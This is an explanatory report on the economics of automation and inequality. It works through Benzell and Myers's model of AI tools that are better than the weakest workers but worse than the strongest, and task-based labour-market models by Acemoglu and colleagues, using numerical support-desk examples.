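# Automation that is better than the worst workers but not the best, and its predicted effect on inequality

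## The claim and the ideas needed to follow it

Automation, in economics, means that a machine does a task in place of a person. Its effect on inequality depends partly on how good the machine is compared with the people who usually do the task, and on many tasks today's AI systems fall within the human range. Suppose that at a software company's support desk, the newest agent finds the cause of a customer's fault in five cases out of ten, the best agent in nine, and the company's AI system in seven. The newest agent does better by using the system's diagnoses and the best agent by ignoring them, so the gap between the two shrinks from four cases in ten to two. The economist Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, cites a study of more than 5,000 support agents in which the less experienced resolved 30% more issues an hour with an AI tool and the most experienced barely gained.

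In this report, the intermediate stage is the period when a machine is better at a task than the weakest workers who do it but worse than the strongest. The machine's capability is how well it does the task, measured on the same scale as workers' skill. The stage is defined for one task at one date. For example, a customer-support system may already recall the product manual better than any human agent but still be worse than the newest agent at judging whether an angry customer is about to cancel.

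Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, predict that under two conditions automation narrows the output gap, the difference in output between stronger and weaker workers in the same job. The AI must be better than the worst workers but not better than the best, and workers' skills must correlate positively, meaning that workers who are better at one of the job's tasks tend to be better at the others.

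Whether the AI narrows the gap between workers depends on how their skills are related. Suppose a support job consists of finding the fault and then explaining the fix. If the agent who is bad at finding faults is also bad at explaining, that agent has the lower output, and the AI's diagnosis narrows the gap. But if the most productive agent is a superb explainer who is mediocre at finding faults, and a colleague with the opposite talents gets less done overall, the same AI helps the more productive agent more and widens the gap.

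The prediction also stops holding when the system gets more than nine cases in ten right, because both agents then take its diagnosis and differ only in how well they explain it. A correct diagnosis is worth more when it is explained better, so each further improvement adds more to the stronger agent's output than to the weaker one's. In the January revision of their paper, Benzell and Myers (2026) say that the gap narrows and then widens in many of the cases they study. They first offered the claim about the intermediate stage rather tentatively, as a likely reason why most experiments up to 2025 found that AI tools reduced the gap.

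### Tasks and who does them

*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. The distinction matters because a worker can move between tasks, and a machine can take over one task in a job and leave the rest. At airports, machines now assign seats and dispense boarding passes, but gate agents still rebook stranded passengers, using computers to find another flight quickly.

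A task-based model is an economic model in which output comes from many tasks, each assigned to some kind of worker or to a machine. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, use the example of a smartphone. Producing one involves designing it, making the chip and battery, assembling the parts, checking quality and marketing it. The assembly alone could be done by craft workers, by low-skill workers, by people using computerized equipment or by robots. Earlier models did not divide production into tasks, and treated a new technology as multiplying the output of skilled or unskilled labour. In the standard versions, a technology that favoured skilled workers always raised the real wages of unskilled workers too, even as inequality grew. In a task-based model, machines can take over a group's work and lower its pay.

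Who gets which task depends on absolute and comparative advantage. If an experienced support agent can diagnose six faults or write up twelve cases in an hour, and a newcomer can diagnose two or write up eight, she has an absolute advantage in both tasks. But she could write up only two cases in the time she takes to diagnose a fault, while he could write up four in the time he takes. He therefore has a comparative advantage in writing up, and the desk gets the most done if he does that while she diagnoses. Whether a machine gets a task similarly depends on its cost relative to a worker's. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used robots heavily in its Japanese plants but far more sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth as high, though the robots were presumably as capable in both countries.

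Benzell and Myers's model differs from models of the whole economy in that price plays no role. A worker hands over a task whenever the machine would do it better than that worker, which is a test of absolute advantage. An employer choosing between a person and a machine will consider price, and so can give a task to a cheap system that does it worse than most of the staff, or keep low-paid workers when an excellent system is available.

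Tasks also differ in how they combine. They are complementary when doing one better raises the value of doing the other well. Finding a fault and explaining the fix are complementary, since a perfect diagnosis is worth little if the customer cannot follow the explanation. Tasks are substitutable when more of one makes up for less of the other, as when a desk answers some questions by telephone and others by e-mail. Because the tasks in a job complement each other, the output gap can reopen once the machine does one of them better than everyone.

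Economists distinguish automation, in which a machine takes over a task (a welding robot), from augmentation, in which a machine makes a person more productive at a task the person still does (a better drill). AI tools blur the line, since a worker who copies the system's diagnosis has automated the diagnosis but become more productive in the job as a whole. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that the share of collaborative use, in which the AI complements the user's abilities, rose slightly in February 2026. In its previous report, automated use made up most of the traffic reaching Claude from other software.

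Acemoglu and colleagues warn that augmentation is not always good for workers, nor automation always bad. For example, if customers want only so much drilling, a better drill can lower drillers' pay. A technology may also simplify a task so that it requires less skill. Less skilled workers then gain most, and Lichtinger points out that outsiders can enter an occupation whose difficulty used to protect its workers from competition.

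The model of Benzell and Myers does not cover effects of this kind, because it holds the jobs and the workforce fixed and considers only what each worker produces. That is partial equilibrium analysis, and it matches what an experiment measures. General equilibrium analysis lets jobs, prices and wages all adjust. In it, automation has a displacement effect, which lowers a group's pay when machines take its tasks, and a productivity effect, which raises everyone's pay when production gets cheaper. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) take up an argument by Acemoglu and Restrepo that the worst technologies for workers are those that replace people without making production much cheaper, such as self-checkout in shops. Displaced workers also look for other tasks, so they compete with groups whose own tasks were not automated.

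### Four kinds of inequality

A headline that AI "reduces inequality" could refer to any of four quantities, and Benzell and Myers make a claim only about the output gap. That gap can be measured as a ratio or as an absolute difference. If a weak agent goes from solving two problems an hour to five while a strong one goes from four to eight, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.6 but the difference grows from two problems to three. Benzell and Myers use the absolute difference. In the simplest version of their model, once an AI has passed the best worker, its further progress widens the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged, so the reversal they predict is less alarming for a reader who cares about ratios.

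Wage gaps within an occupation need not follow differences in output, because many employers pay by the hour or by seniority. But there is some evidence that the two move together. The OECD's *What impact has AI had on wage inequality?* covers 19 countries from 2014 to 2018 and ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far the work relies on abilities in which AI has advanced. Wage inequality within occupations fell more, or rose less, where exposure was higher. This was before generative AI, and few firms used AI at all, so the link may well have some other cause. The OECD also notes that wage gaps may have narrowed because the weakest performers left.

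Wage gaps between occupations are a separate measure, and in the same data they had no relation to exposure. Wage inequality across the whole workforce, often given as the 90–10 ratio (the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th), combines the gaps within occupations with the gaps between them. Lichtinger objects to the optimistic reading of the experiments because every participant in them does the same task, whereas in the economy at large AI might raise the productivity of well-paid office work and hardly affect low-paid services. The effects can be similarly uneven inside a law firm, where a first-year associate drafts memos and a partner looks after the clients.

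The last idea is the division of income between labour and capital, that is, between people paid for work and people who own firms, machines and software. In the models of Acemoglu and colleagues, automation always lowers labour's share. This can increase inequality even when wages become more equal. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) simulate the British economy in *AI Adoption and Inequality* and find that AI could make wages more equal but wealth much less equal, because the high earners whose tasks it takes over also own the most capital.

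An invented firm shows how these measures can move in different directions. Each hour, six new support agents solve two problems each and six experienced agents solve four each, and customers pay $400 for all 36. Every agent earns $20 an hour, and the engineer who maintains the software earns $50. An AI tool then raises the new agents' output to three problems an hour, which narrows the output gap from two problems to one. But customers still bring only 36 problems an hour, which the six experienced agents and four of the new ones can handle, so the firm lets the other two go. Rival firms now want engineers who can run such a system, so the firm raises its engineer's pay to $60.

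The ten remaining agents still earn the same as one another, so the wage gap within the occupation has not changed. The engineer used to earn 2.5 times an agent's wage and now earns three times as much. Total wages have dropped from $290 an hour to $260, or from 72.5% of revenue to 65%, and the rest goes to the owners of the firm and its software. An experiment on the twelve agents would have shown only that the gap in their output narrowed. The outcome depends on demand. If better service had brought in 42 problems an hour, there would have been work for all twelve agents.

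### Computers and routine work

Earlier computers took over routine tasks, which Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, defined as tasks a machine could do by following explicit rules. Much of bookkeeping was routine, as was monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. Driving through city traffic was not, because nobody could write down the rules. They combined descriptions of what each job involved with US employment data for 1960 to 1998, and found that people did less and less routine work from the 1970s on, with the shift concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. Much of this work was done by people in the middle of the wage distribution, so employment grew at the top and the bottom and shrank in between, which economists call job polarization. In the United States this pattern was strong from 2000 to 2010 and then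 weakened. Deming and colleagues found that it had stopped by 2016. Over the next six years, the employment shares of low-skilled and middle-skilled jobs each fell by about two percentage points, while the share of high-skilled jobs rose by a little over four.

Present AI learns from examples instead of written rules, and it can be applied to work that Autor and colleagues treated as safe from automation in 2003. They listed medical diagnosis, legal writing and persuading among the nonroutine tasks in which computers would make people more valuable. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, split 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps and applied exposure measures from different years to them. A well-known 2013 measure ranked hands-on work with tools as the most exposed and planning and design as the least. Recent measures reverse that ranking, though Gao and Huang think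 that part of the reversal reflects what each era counted as automation. Rockall and colleagues find that roughly 60% of British workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations highly exposed to AI, against 15% at the 10th percentile. So AI need not hollow out middle-wage work as earlier automation did, but exposure is a poor guide to what will happen instead. It measures how much of an occupation's work AI might affect, while the claim of Benzell and Myers depends on whether AI does that work better than the occupation's weakest workers and worse than its strongest.

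## A model of one job with two tasks

Economists who test an AI tool on a group of workers usually rank them by their output before the tool arrived, split them into a high-output and a low-output half, and compare the two halves' gains. If the low-output half gains more, they report that the tool reduced inequality. Benzell and Myers wrote their model to describe this exercise. Many people treat the result as a forecast, which assumes that a better version of the tool would keep changing the gap in the same direction. The model can be used to check that assumption.

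Two workers represent the two halves, and their job has two tasks. At the support desk, these are diagnosing the fault and explaining the fix. The model represents each worker's skill at each task as a number, and does the same for the machine's capability.

### From skills to output

A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. Benzell and Myers use a standard one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weight on the two tasks it reads:

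Y = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the agent's output, a is the quality of the diagnosis, and b is the quality of the explanation. ρ (rho) is a number, at most 1, that determines how far good work on one task makes up for bad work on the other. The function's name comes from firms that buy their inputs. When the relative price of two inputs changes by 1%, a firm with this production function changes the ratio in which it uses them by a constant percentage, 1/(1 − ρ).

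In a model without prices, ρ matters because it determines how much output an agent loses by having uneven skills. An agent with skill 2 at diagnosing and 8 at explaining produces the plain average, 5, when ρ is 1, and 4.5 when ρ is 0.5. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √(ab), which gives 4; economists call this the Cobb–Douglas case. Output is 3.2 when ρ is −1, and it approaches 2, the worse of the two skills, as ρ falls without limit. The tasks are complementary to some degree whenever ρ is below 1, but economists usually call them complements only when ρ is below 0 and substitutes when it is above 0.

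Agents hand over a task only to a machine that does it better than they do, so the quality of the work is the agent's skill or the machine's capability, whichever is higher. An agent with diagnosing skill 4 gains nothing from a machine of capability 3, but with a machine of capability 5 she diagnoses as well as everyone else who uses it.

### One agent is better at both tasks

Suppose the stronger agent has skill 4 at diagnosing and 8 at explaining, and the weaker agent has 1 and 2. These numbers are invented, but they make the two skills positively correlated, as the prediction requires. A machine that can diagnose but not explain then becomes available, and it improves over the years. With Cobb–Douglas output, the two agents produce the following.

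| Machine's capability at diagnosing | Weaker agent's output | Stronger agent's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1.41 | 5.66 | 4.24 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 5.66 | 3.66 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 9 | 4.24 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 16 | 5.66 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 2 |

Up to capability 4, only the weaker agent uses the machine, and the difference in output between the two agents shrinks. Beyond 4 both use it, and each improvement adds twice as much to the stronger agent's output, because she explains four times as well and output is proportional to the square root of explaining skill. At capability 9 the difference returns to its original size. At 16 the weaker agent produces as much as the stronger one did without the machine, but the difference is larger than at any lower capability.

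The difference narrows more slowly before it stops narrowing. Progress from capability 1 to 2 reduces it by 0.59, but progress from 3 to 4 reduces it by only 0.38. Benzell and Myers point out that a firm running a pilot could notice this slowdown. The slowdown would be a poor warning, though, because the weaker agent's gains shrink in the same way however far ahead the stronger agent is.

The difference starts to widen when the machine passes the stronger agent, but the difference exceeds its original size only much later. If the stronger agent is B times as good as the weaker one at both tasks, that happens when the machine's capability reaches (√B + 1)² times the weaker agent's skill. In the example B is 4, so the machine has to be nine times as good as the weaker agent and more than twice as good as the stronger one. The closer the two agents are in skill, the further the machine must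 surpass the stronger one, up to a limit of four times her skill.

Some tasks do not leave the machine that much room to improve. If skill means the share of faults diagnosed correctly, nothing can do better than ten out of ten. Suppose, as before, that the newest agent gets five cases in ten right and the best agent gets nine, and that the best agent explains better in the same proportion. By the time the machine gets nine in ten right, the difference in the agents' output has fallen by 43%. A machine that never errs would raise the difference only slightly, to 40% below its starting level, so AI permanently narrows the gap on a task like this. Where skill means speed or some other quantity without a ceiling, the difference can grow past its original size.

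Adding a third, middling agent with skills 2 and 4 complicates the idea of a single turning point. She produces 2.83 without the machine and starts using it when its capability reaches 2. It then helps her more than it helps the weakest agent, because she explains better. As the machine improves from 2 to 4, during the intermediate stage, the difference between the weakest and the middling agent widens from 0.83 to 1.17, while the difference between the middling and the strongest narrows from 2.83 to 1.66. An experiment that compares the bottom half of a workforce with the top half combines such changes into one average, even though they can go in opposite directions.

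### Difference or ratio

The last column of the table shows the ratio of the two outputs. Unlike the figures in the column beside it, this ratio falls from 4 to 2 and stays there, however good the machine becomes.

Benzell and Myers's terms can mislead here, because both refer to differences. They call the stronger worker's output minus the weaker worker's "relative inequality", and the absolute value of that number "absolute inequality". They mention that common statistics such as the Gini coefficient divide differences by the general level of output. They skip this step because it is for comparing different settings, and they always consider the same one. But output changes within their setting. In the example, the agents' combined output rises from 7.07 to 16.97 as the machine's capability rises to 16.

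How the ratio moves once the machine has passed the best worker depends on ρ. The same skills give these results in the CES formula:

| Machine's capability | Complementary tasks (ρ = −1): difference, ratio | Cobb–Douglas (ρ → 0): difference, ratio | Substitutable tasks (ρ = 0.5): difference, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 4.00, 4 | 4.24, 4 | 4.37, 4 |
| 4 | 2.67, 2 | 2.83, 2 | 2.91, 2 |
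| 16 | 7.11, 3 | 5.66, 2 | 4.33, 1.59 |

When the tasks are complementary, the weaker agent soon stops gaining from better diagnoses while the stronger one keeps gaining. The ratio rises from 2 back to 3, and approaches 4 if the machine improves without limit. When the tasks are substitutable, very good diagnoses make up for poor explanations, so the ratio keeps falling, to about 1.6 at capability 16 and towards 1 in the long run, even though the difference is growing again. The predicted reversal therefore holds for the difference whenever ρ is below 1, but for the ratio only when ρ is below 0. Measuring how much each group gained from a diagnosing tool is not enough to determine ρ, so an experiment that does only this cannot show whether the ratio will rise or fall.

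Neither measure is the correct one. In *Assessing Inequality in the Presence of Growth*, Subramanian (2015) complains that empirical work relies almost entirely on ratios, and quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's 1976 remark that judging the inequality of two incomes by their difference is no less legitimate. The choice of measure can also determine whether inequality rises or falls in real data. According to *Global Inequality*, inequality among the world's people fell substantially between 1975 and 2010 on relative measures and rose considerably on absolute ones.

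Subramanian discusses one compromise measure, which treats inequality as unchanged when half of every small addition to total income is divided equally and the other half in proportion to what people already have. By this measure, the gap in the Cobb–Douglas example still narrows until capability 4 and then widens, but it returns to its original size only at a capability of about 29, compared with 9 for the plain difference.

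The difference in output between strong and weak agents is the natural measure for someone running the support desk, since it is the number of cases lost when a weak agent takes a strong one's shift. Wage statistics such as the 90–10 ratio are ratios, so they might never show a reopening of the gap in Benzell and Myers's sense, even if every agent's pay matched her output exactly.

### Each agent is better at one task

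The agents now have opposite talents. The diagnoser has skill 4 at diagnosing and 1 at explaining, and the explainer has skill 1 at diagnosing and 2 at explaining. With Cobb–Douglas output, the diagnoser produces 2 and the explainer 1.41, so the diagnoser is the stronger worker by the usual ranking.

If the machine diagnoses, the explainer starts using it at capability 1, matches the diagnoser's output at capability 2, and then pulls ahead. The diagnoser has no reason to use the machine until capability 4, when the explainer produces 2.83 and the diagnoser 2. From then on both use the machine's diagnoses, and the gap between their outputs grows with every improvement, reaching 1.66 at capability 16.

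When the machine's capability is about 3.3, the difference in output between the two agents is 0.59, the same as at the start, but the agents have changed places. Researchers who compared only the spread of output before and after could miss this entirely, so Benzell and Myers recommend following individual workers over time. The usual comparison of gains has a different flaw in this case. The explainer belongs to the initially low-output half, so each further gain counts as a fall in inequality, long after the explainer has become the more productive agent and the gap has started to grow.

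A machine that explains has the opposite effect. The diagnoser, who already produces more, is the worse explainer and so uses the machine first. When the machine reaches capability 2, the diagnoser produces 2.83 and the explainer still produces 1.41. Beyond that point both use it, and the gap in output keeps widening, reaching 2 at capability 4.

At capability 1.5 this machine is in its intermediate stage: it explains better than the worst explainer on the desk and worse than the best. It still widens the gap, because the worst explainer is the most productive agent. "Better than the worst workers" could mean the workers who are worst at the task or those who are worst at the job. These are the same people when skills correlate positively, which is why Benzell and Myers need that condition. Their theory of how firms recruit implies that opposite talents may be more common inside a firm than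 in the population.

### Direction and speed of the change

Benzell and Myers also work out the sign of the effect for the general CES formula when a machine does one of the two tasks. The table gives the direction in each case, with the ranges of capability for the example's skills when output is Cobb–Douglas.

| Workers' skills | Machine's task | Range of capability | Difference in output, ignoring who leads |
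|---|---|---|---|
| Positive correlation | Diagnosing | 1 to 4 | Narrows |
| Positive correlation | Diagnosing | Above 4 | Widens |
| Positive correlation | Explaining | 2 to 8 | Narrows |
| Positive correlation | Explaining | Above 8 | Widens |
| Negative correlation | Diagnosing | 1 to 2 | Narrows |
| Negative correlation | Diagnosing | Above 2 | Widens, with the explainer ahead |
| Negative correlation | Explaining | Above 1 | Widens |

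In every case, the difference eventually grows if the machine keeps improving. This result is for one machine and two tasks, where the agents always differ at the task the machine cannot do.

When one agent is better at both tasks, the size of the initial advantage does not affect how fast the gap narrows, because only the weaker agent is using the machine. Once both use it, a larger advantage makes the gap widen faster. The same tool would therefore cause a sharper reversal in a workforce of novices and experts than in one where everyone is about equally skilled.

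In Benzell and Myers's October 2025 version, the initial advantage has no effect when talents are opposite. That seems wrong for a machine that explains. If a machine of capability 4 takes over the explaining, it adds 2 to the output of a diagnoser with skill 4 and 3 to that of a diagnoser with skill 9, while the explainer gains 0.59 in both cases. The gap between diagnoser and explainer therefore widens more when the diagnoser's skills are more lopsided.

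The effect of ρ on how fast the gap changes depends on which task limits the agent. In the earlier example, the weaker agent has skill 2 at explaining and the machine diagnoses. Until the machine's capability reaches 2, diagnosis limits this agent. Improving it matters most when the tasks are complementary, so the gap narrows faster at a low ρ. Between 2 and 4, explaining limits the agent, and the gap narrows faster when the tasks are substitutable. After the machine has passed both agents, substitutability slows the widening of the gap. Substitutability also mostly dampens the change when the agents have opposite talents.

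### A machine for each task

The gap can close completely if one machine diagnoses and another explains. With the first pair of agents, a diagnosing machine of capability 4 and an explaining machine of capability 8 match the stronger agent at both tasks, so both agents produce 5.66. Benzell and Myers conclude that balanced progress across tasks is the fastest way to equality.

Progress on only one task can undo this reduction in inequality. A diagnosing machine of capability 16 on its own leaves a difference in output of 5.66, compared with 4.24 before any machine arrived. Adding a machine that explains at capability 4, only half as well as the stronger agent, raises the weaker agent's output to 8 and reduces the difference to 3.31. In this example, the difference is even smaller, at 2.83, with two middling machines, one that diagnoses at capability 2 and one that explains at capability 4.

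When the agents have opposite talents, the gap has more room to grow, because each machine helps a different agent. The order in which the machines arrive then matters. If the explaining machine comes first and reaches capability 2, the diagnoser's lead grows from 0.59 to 1.41. If a diagnosing machine then reaches capability 4, the lead disappears. The gap therefore widens and then narrows, which is the reverse of the main prediction.

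According to the abstract of the first version of Benzell and Myers, inequality may decrease and then increase "or vice versa". The January 2026 abstract includes only the decrease followed by the increase. That fits the results for a single machine, none of which shows the difference growing and then shrinking, a sequence that needs more than one machine.

The complete equality at the end is partly an artefact of the model, as Benzell and Myers acknowledge. The agents produce the same amount because machines do both tasks. Real jobs also have tasks that no machine yet does, and people differ in their skill at those. Suppose the job also involves calming angry customers, at which the stronger agent has skill 8 and the weaker 1, and that output is the cube root of the three qualities multiplied together. Without machines the two agents produce 6.35 and 1.26. With machines of capability 27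 for diagnosing and explaining, they produce 18 and 9. The ratio between them falls from about 5 to 2, but the difference grows from 5.09 to 9, all of it now due to their unequal skill at calming customers.

Benzell and Myers therefore expect the range of available tools to matter a great deal. Tools that are moderately good at many tasks would help people with their weakest skills and narrow the differences between them, while a tool that excels at a few tasks would favour workers who are good at the tasks it cannot do.

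### Assumptions behind the numbers

The agents in the model always know whether the machine is better than they are. Suppose instead that the stronger agent, with diagnosing skill 4, trusts a machine of capability 2. Her output drops from 5.66 to 4. The weaker agent, who is right to use the same machine, produces 2, so the gap between them is 2. It would have been 3.66 if the stronger agent had relied on herself. An experiment would therefore show a large reduction in inequality that came mostly from the stronger agent's lower output. If the weaker agent instead distrusts a machine of capability 4 and refuses to use it, the gap stays at 4.24.

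Measuring capability with a single number also leaves out variation from case to case. An agent who diagnoses nine faults in ten might learn something from a system that gets only seven right, if it solves the one she misses and she can recognise that its answer is correct. In the model, each task goes wholly to the person or wholly to the machine, and the strongest worker gains nothing during the intermediate stage.

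The model also assumes that the machine is free. If using it cost one unit of output, the weaker agent would start using it when its capability reached about 2.9 instead of 1, and the stronger agent at about 5.5 instead of 4. Between the old and new thresholds, each agent would keep diagnosing by hand even though the machine did it better. The gap between the agents, after subtracting the price of the machine, would be smallest at about 5.5, so a price delays the point at which the gap starts to grow.

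Freed time has the opposite effect, which Benzell and Myers's model leaves out. In that model, an agent who hands over the diagnosing has time to spare but does not explain any better. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, studies a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among many tasks whose qualities multiply, so that one bad part can ruin the whole product, as a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the rest and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Gans gives two examples in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. A manager who no longer does the scheduling can prepare better for a difficult negotiation, and a lawyer who no longer reviews documents can think harder about strategy.

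The result of the first example changes considerably if agents can spend the time they save on the other task. Suppose each agent used to split the hour evenly between the tasks, and that the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. An agent who hands over the diagnosing can then explain twice as well, so it becomes worthwhile to use a machine that diagnoses only half as well as the agent does. The stronger agent, with diagnosing skill 4, therefore starts using the machine when its capability reaches 2. The difference between the two agents is smallest at that point and returns to its original size at capability 4.5, half the earlier figure.

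So the gap begins to widen again while the machine is still clearly worse than the best worker. If freed time matters this much, the rule that AI narrows the gap until it overtakes the strongest people fails in the upper part of the intermediate stage, even when skills are perfectly positively correlated. Assuming that quality is proportional to time may overstate the value of freed time, since a second half-hour spent explaining the same fix probably adds less than the first. With smaller returns to extra time, the turning point would lie between 2 and 4.

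The last assumption is that everyone gets the same quality of work from the machine. Benzell and Myers concede that their predictions become less clear-cut if using it well is a separate skill, particularly one that correlates negatively with the other skills. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) calls this skill "AI interaction competence" and reports that training and some guidance on how to approach the work reduced the spread in people's results without lowering the average. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) found that less educated adults gained much more from an AI assistant on a business problem than better educated ones did, but concluded that differences in education and ability still affect how well people use it.

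The January 2026 abstract of Benzell and Myers replaces the first version's term for the technology's quality, "capability", with "effective skill". The new term makes it clearer that the machine's quality is on the same scale as a worker's skill. It also suggests a way to relax the assumption, by letting a machine's effective skill vary between users.

In the first example, suppose a diagnosing machine performs at 4 for an average user, the same as the best diagnoser on the desk. It performs at 6 for the stronger agent, who asks it better questions, and at 2 for the weaker one. The stronger agent then produces 6.93 and the weaker one 2, a difference of 4.93, which is larger than without the machine. If instead the weaker agent were better at using the machine, and it performed at 6 for her and at 2 for the stronger agent, the stronger agent would ignore it and the difference would fall to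 2.19.

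## Models of the whole labour market

The two agents at the support desk keep their jobs and pay whatever the machine does. Models of the whole economy let jobs and pay change, and most of them assume that each task goes to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. That assumption makes it hard to see the intermediate stage, which matters so much in Benzell and Myers's model.

### Cost per unit

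Suppose a low-skill worker produces 1 unit of a task an hour and earns $15, while a high-skill worker produces 4 units and earns $80. Employers give the task to the low-skill worker because each unit costs $15, compared with $20 from the high-skill worker. A machine that produces 2 units an hour is in the intermediate stage, since it is better than the low-skill worker but worse than the high-skill one. Employers will use it only if it costs less than $30 an hour, because above that price each unit costs more than the $15 they already pay.

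The same arithmetic applies to any machine. Firms will still use a machine that produces half a unit an hour, half as much as the low-skill worker, if it costs less than $7.50 an hour. They will not use one that produces 5 units an hour, more than either worker, if it costs $80 an hour. Adoption depends on productivity and price together, so firms do not switch to a machine simply because it becomes more productive than one of the workers.

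Wages determine which workers the machine displaces. If low-skill pay rose to $25 an hour, high-skill workers would take over the task because their output would be cheaper, at $20 a unit. The machine, which produces 2 units an hour, would then replace high-skill workers if it cost less than $40 an hour, even though it is half as productive as they are.

The machine's price also affects how much everybody else gains. At $28 an hour, the machine makes a unit for $14 and saves the employer $1. At $4 an hour, it makes a unit for $2 and saves $13. The low-skill worker loses the task in both cases, but the productivity effect is large only at the lower price.

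This reasoning assumes that several weaker machines or workers can replace a better one. Two slow machines can enter as many invoices as one fast one, but two mediocre diagnosticians cannot replace a good one when only a good one can find the fault. For work like diagnosis, a poor machine may not be worth using however little it costs, and its rank among the workers matters again.

### Low-skill and high-skill automation

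In *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) apply the cost rule to an economy with two kinds of worker. Tasks are ranked from simplest to most complex. Either kind of worker can do any task, but the advantage of high-skill workers grows with complexity. Wages therefore determine the level of complexity at which a unit costs the same from both. Low-skill workers do the tasks below that level and high-skill workers do those above it, except where machines are cheaper.

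Acemoglu and Restrepo order tasks from simplest to most complex and let machines do two separate ranges of them. The first range runs from the simplest task up to a threshold, and the second starts partway up, among the complex tasks. The upper end of each range rises as technology improves, which they call low-skill automation in the first range and high-skill automation in the second. Earlier models ranked workers and machines in a single order of comparative advantage, so machines could not compete with low-skill and high-skill workers at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo dropped that ranking because AI was beginning to do parts of accounting, financial planning and radiology.

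The displacement effect arises because people who lose tasks to machines crowd into the tasks that are left. Acemoglu and Restrepo add it to the productivity effect in one equation:

σ × (% change in wage) = (% change in the group's effective share of tasks) + (% change in output)

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another in the final product. This holds for small changes. The productivity effect grows with the gap between the worker's cost per unit and the machine's, so it is close to zero for a machine that is barely worth buying.

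A hypothetical economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each, which corresponds to σ = 1. Machines do 20 of them, 100 million low-skill workers do 40, and 50 million high-skill workers do the other 40. The two groups earn the same in total, so a high-skill worker earns twice as much as a low-skill one. If machines then take 10 of the low-skill tasks, the high-skill wage becomes 2.67 times the low-skill wage. Low-skill pay drops by a quarter if output stays the same, and output would have to grow by a third to offset the loss. If machines take 10 high-skill tasks instead, the wage ratio falls from 2 to 1.5.

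Some displaced workers move to other tasks, however. Suppose that the high-skill workers who lost 10 tasks underbid low-skill workers for 3 of their tasks. The high-skill group then has 33 tasks and the low-skill group 37, and the wage ratio is about 1.8. Low-skill workers have lost 7.5% of their share of income, even though the technology cannot do any of their tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a ripple effect. It is strongest where the two groups are about equally suited to the tasks on the border between them, and it disappears if machines already do all the tasks on that border.

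"Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) proves that low-skill automation always raises the ratio of high-skill to low-skill wages and that high-skill automation always lowers it. Displaced workers compete for the other group's tasks, which makes the change smaller but cannot reverse it. The effect on each group's wage depends on how much capital is available. When capital is scarce and machines are expensive, either type of automation can reduce both wages. With more capital, only the displaced group loses, and with plenty of it both groups gain. In the long run, investment brings the price of capital back to its normal level. The two wages then cannot both fall, though the displaced group may still be worse off.

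In this model, whether automation raises or lowers wage inequality depends on which workers were doing the task, not on how the machine ranks against them. The machine in the earlier example, which makes 2 units an hour, raises inequality if it takes the task from workers paid $15 and lowers it if it takes the task from workers paid $80. The complexity of the task does not reliably predict the effect either. Where high-skill workers are scarce and expensive, low-skill workers also do the complex tasks that machines are learning, so every kind of automation raises inequality.

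The model assumes that any task can move freely from one person to another, a weakness that Acemoglu and Restrepo mention among the points for further work. In the model, an agent who loses the task of diagnosing picks up another task, but most jobs require people to do several tasks together.

### Why machines may start in the middle

A model with only two kinds of worker has no middle group for machines to replace. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) replaces the two groups with a continuous range of skills to explain why earlier automation hurt middle-wage workers most.

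Suppose an hour of machine time costs $20 in any line of work. A cleaner earns $14 an hour, a clerk $25 and an engineer $70. The machine cleans and files as fast as a person, but it needs ten hours to do what an engineer does in one. Replacing an hour of the cleaner's work would cost $20 and save $14, and replacing an hour of the engineer's work would cost $200 and save $70, so the firm keeps both. It replaces the clerk, because that costs $20 an hour and saves $25.

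Acemoglu and Loebbing call this interior automation. It leaves the simplest tasks to people if

w / a < c / k

where w is the wage of the least skilled workers, a is their output in the simplest task, c is the cost of the machine and k is its output in the same task. The inequality can hold because k is low. This is Autor's older explanation: much manual work relies on know-how that nobody can write down as rules, so machines are bad at it. It can also hold because w is low, which is what Acemoglu and Loebbing add. The cleaner in the example is safe from a machine that cleans exactly as well as she does, because she is cheap.

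That protection weakens when wages at the bottom rise. A minimum wage of $21 would make the cleaner more expensive than the machine, and in the model a high enough minimum wage can move automation down to the simplest tasks and leave some low-skill workers without jobs. A shortage of low-skill workers can have the same effect on automation by raising their pay. The end of the Bracero programme shut about half a million Mexican farmworkers out of American agriculture, and farms replaced them with machinery, according to a study by Clemens, Lewis and Postel that Acemoglu and Loebbing cite.

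While machines do only the tasks in the middle of the range, they push workers towards the tasks at both ends. Relative pay falls most for workers whose skills are closest to the automated tasks, so the gap between the lowest-paid and the middle shrinks while the gap between the middle and the top grows. The average wage rises under assumptions such as a constant cost of capital. Workers near the automated tasks can still lose in absolute terms, mainly at the start, when machines do few tasks and a fall in the price of machines saves little. Later price cuts save more because machines do more tasks by then.

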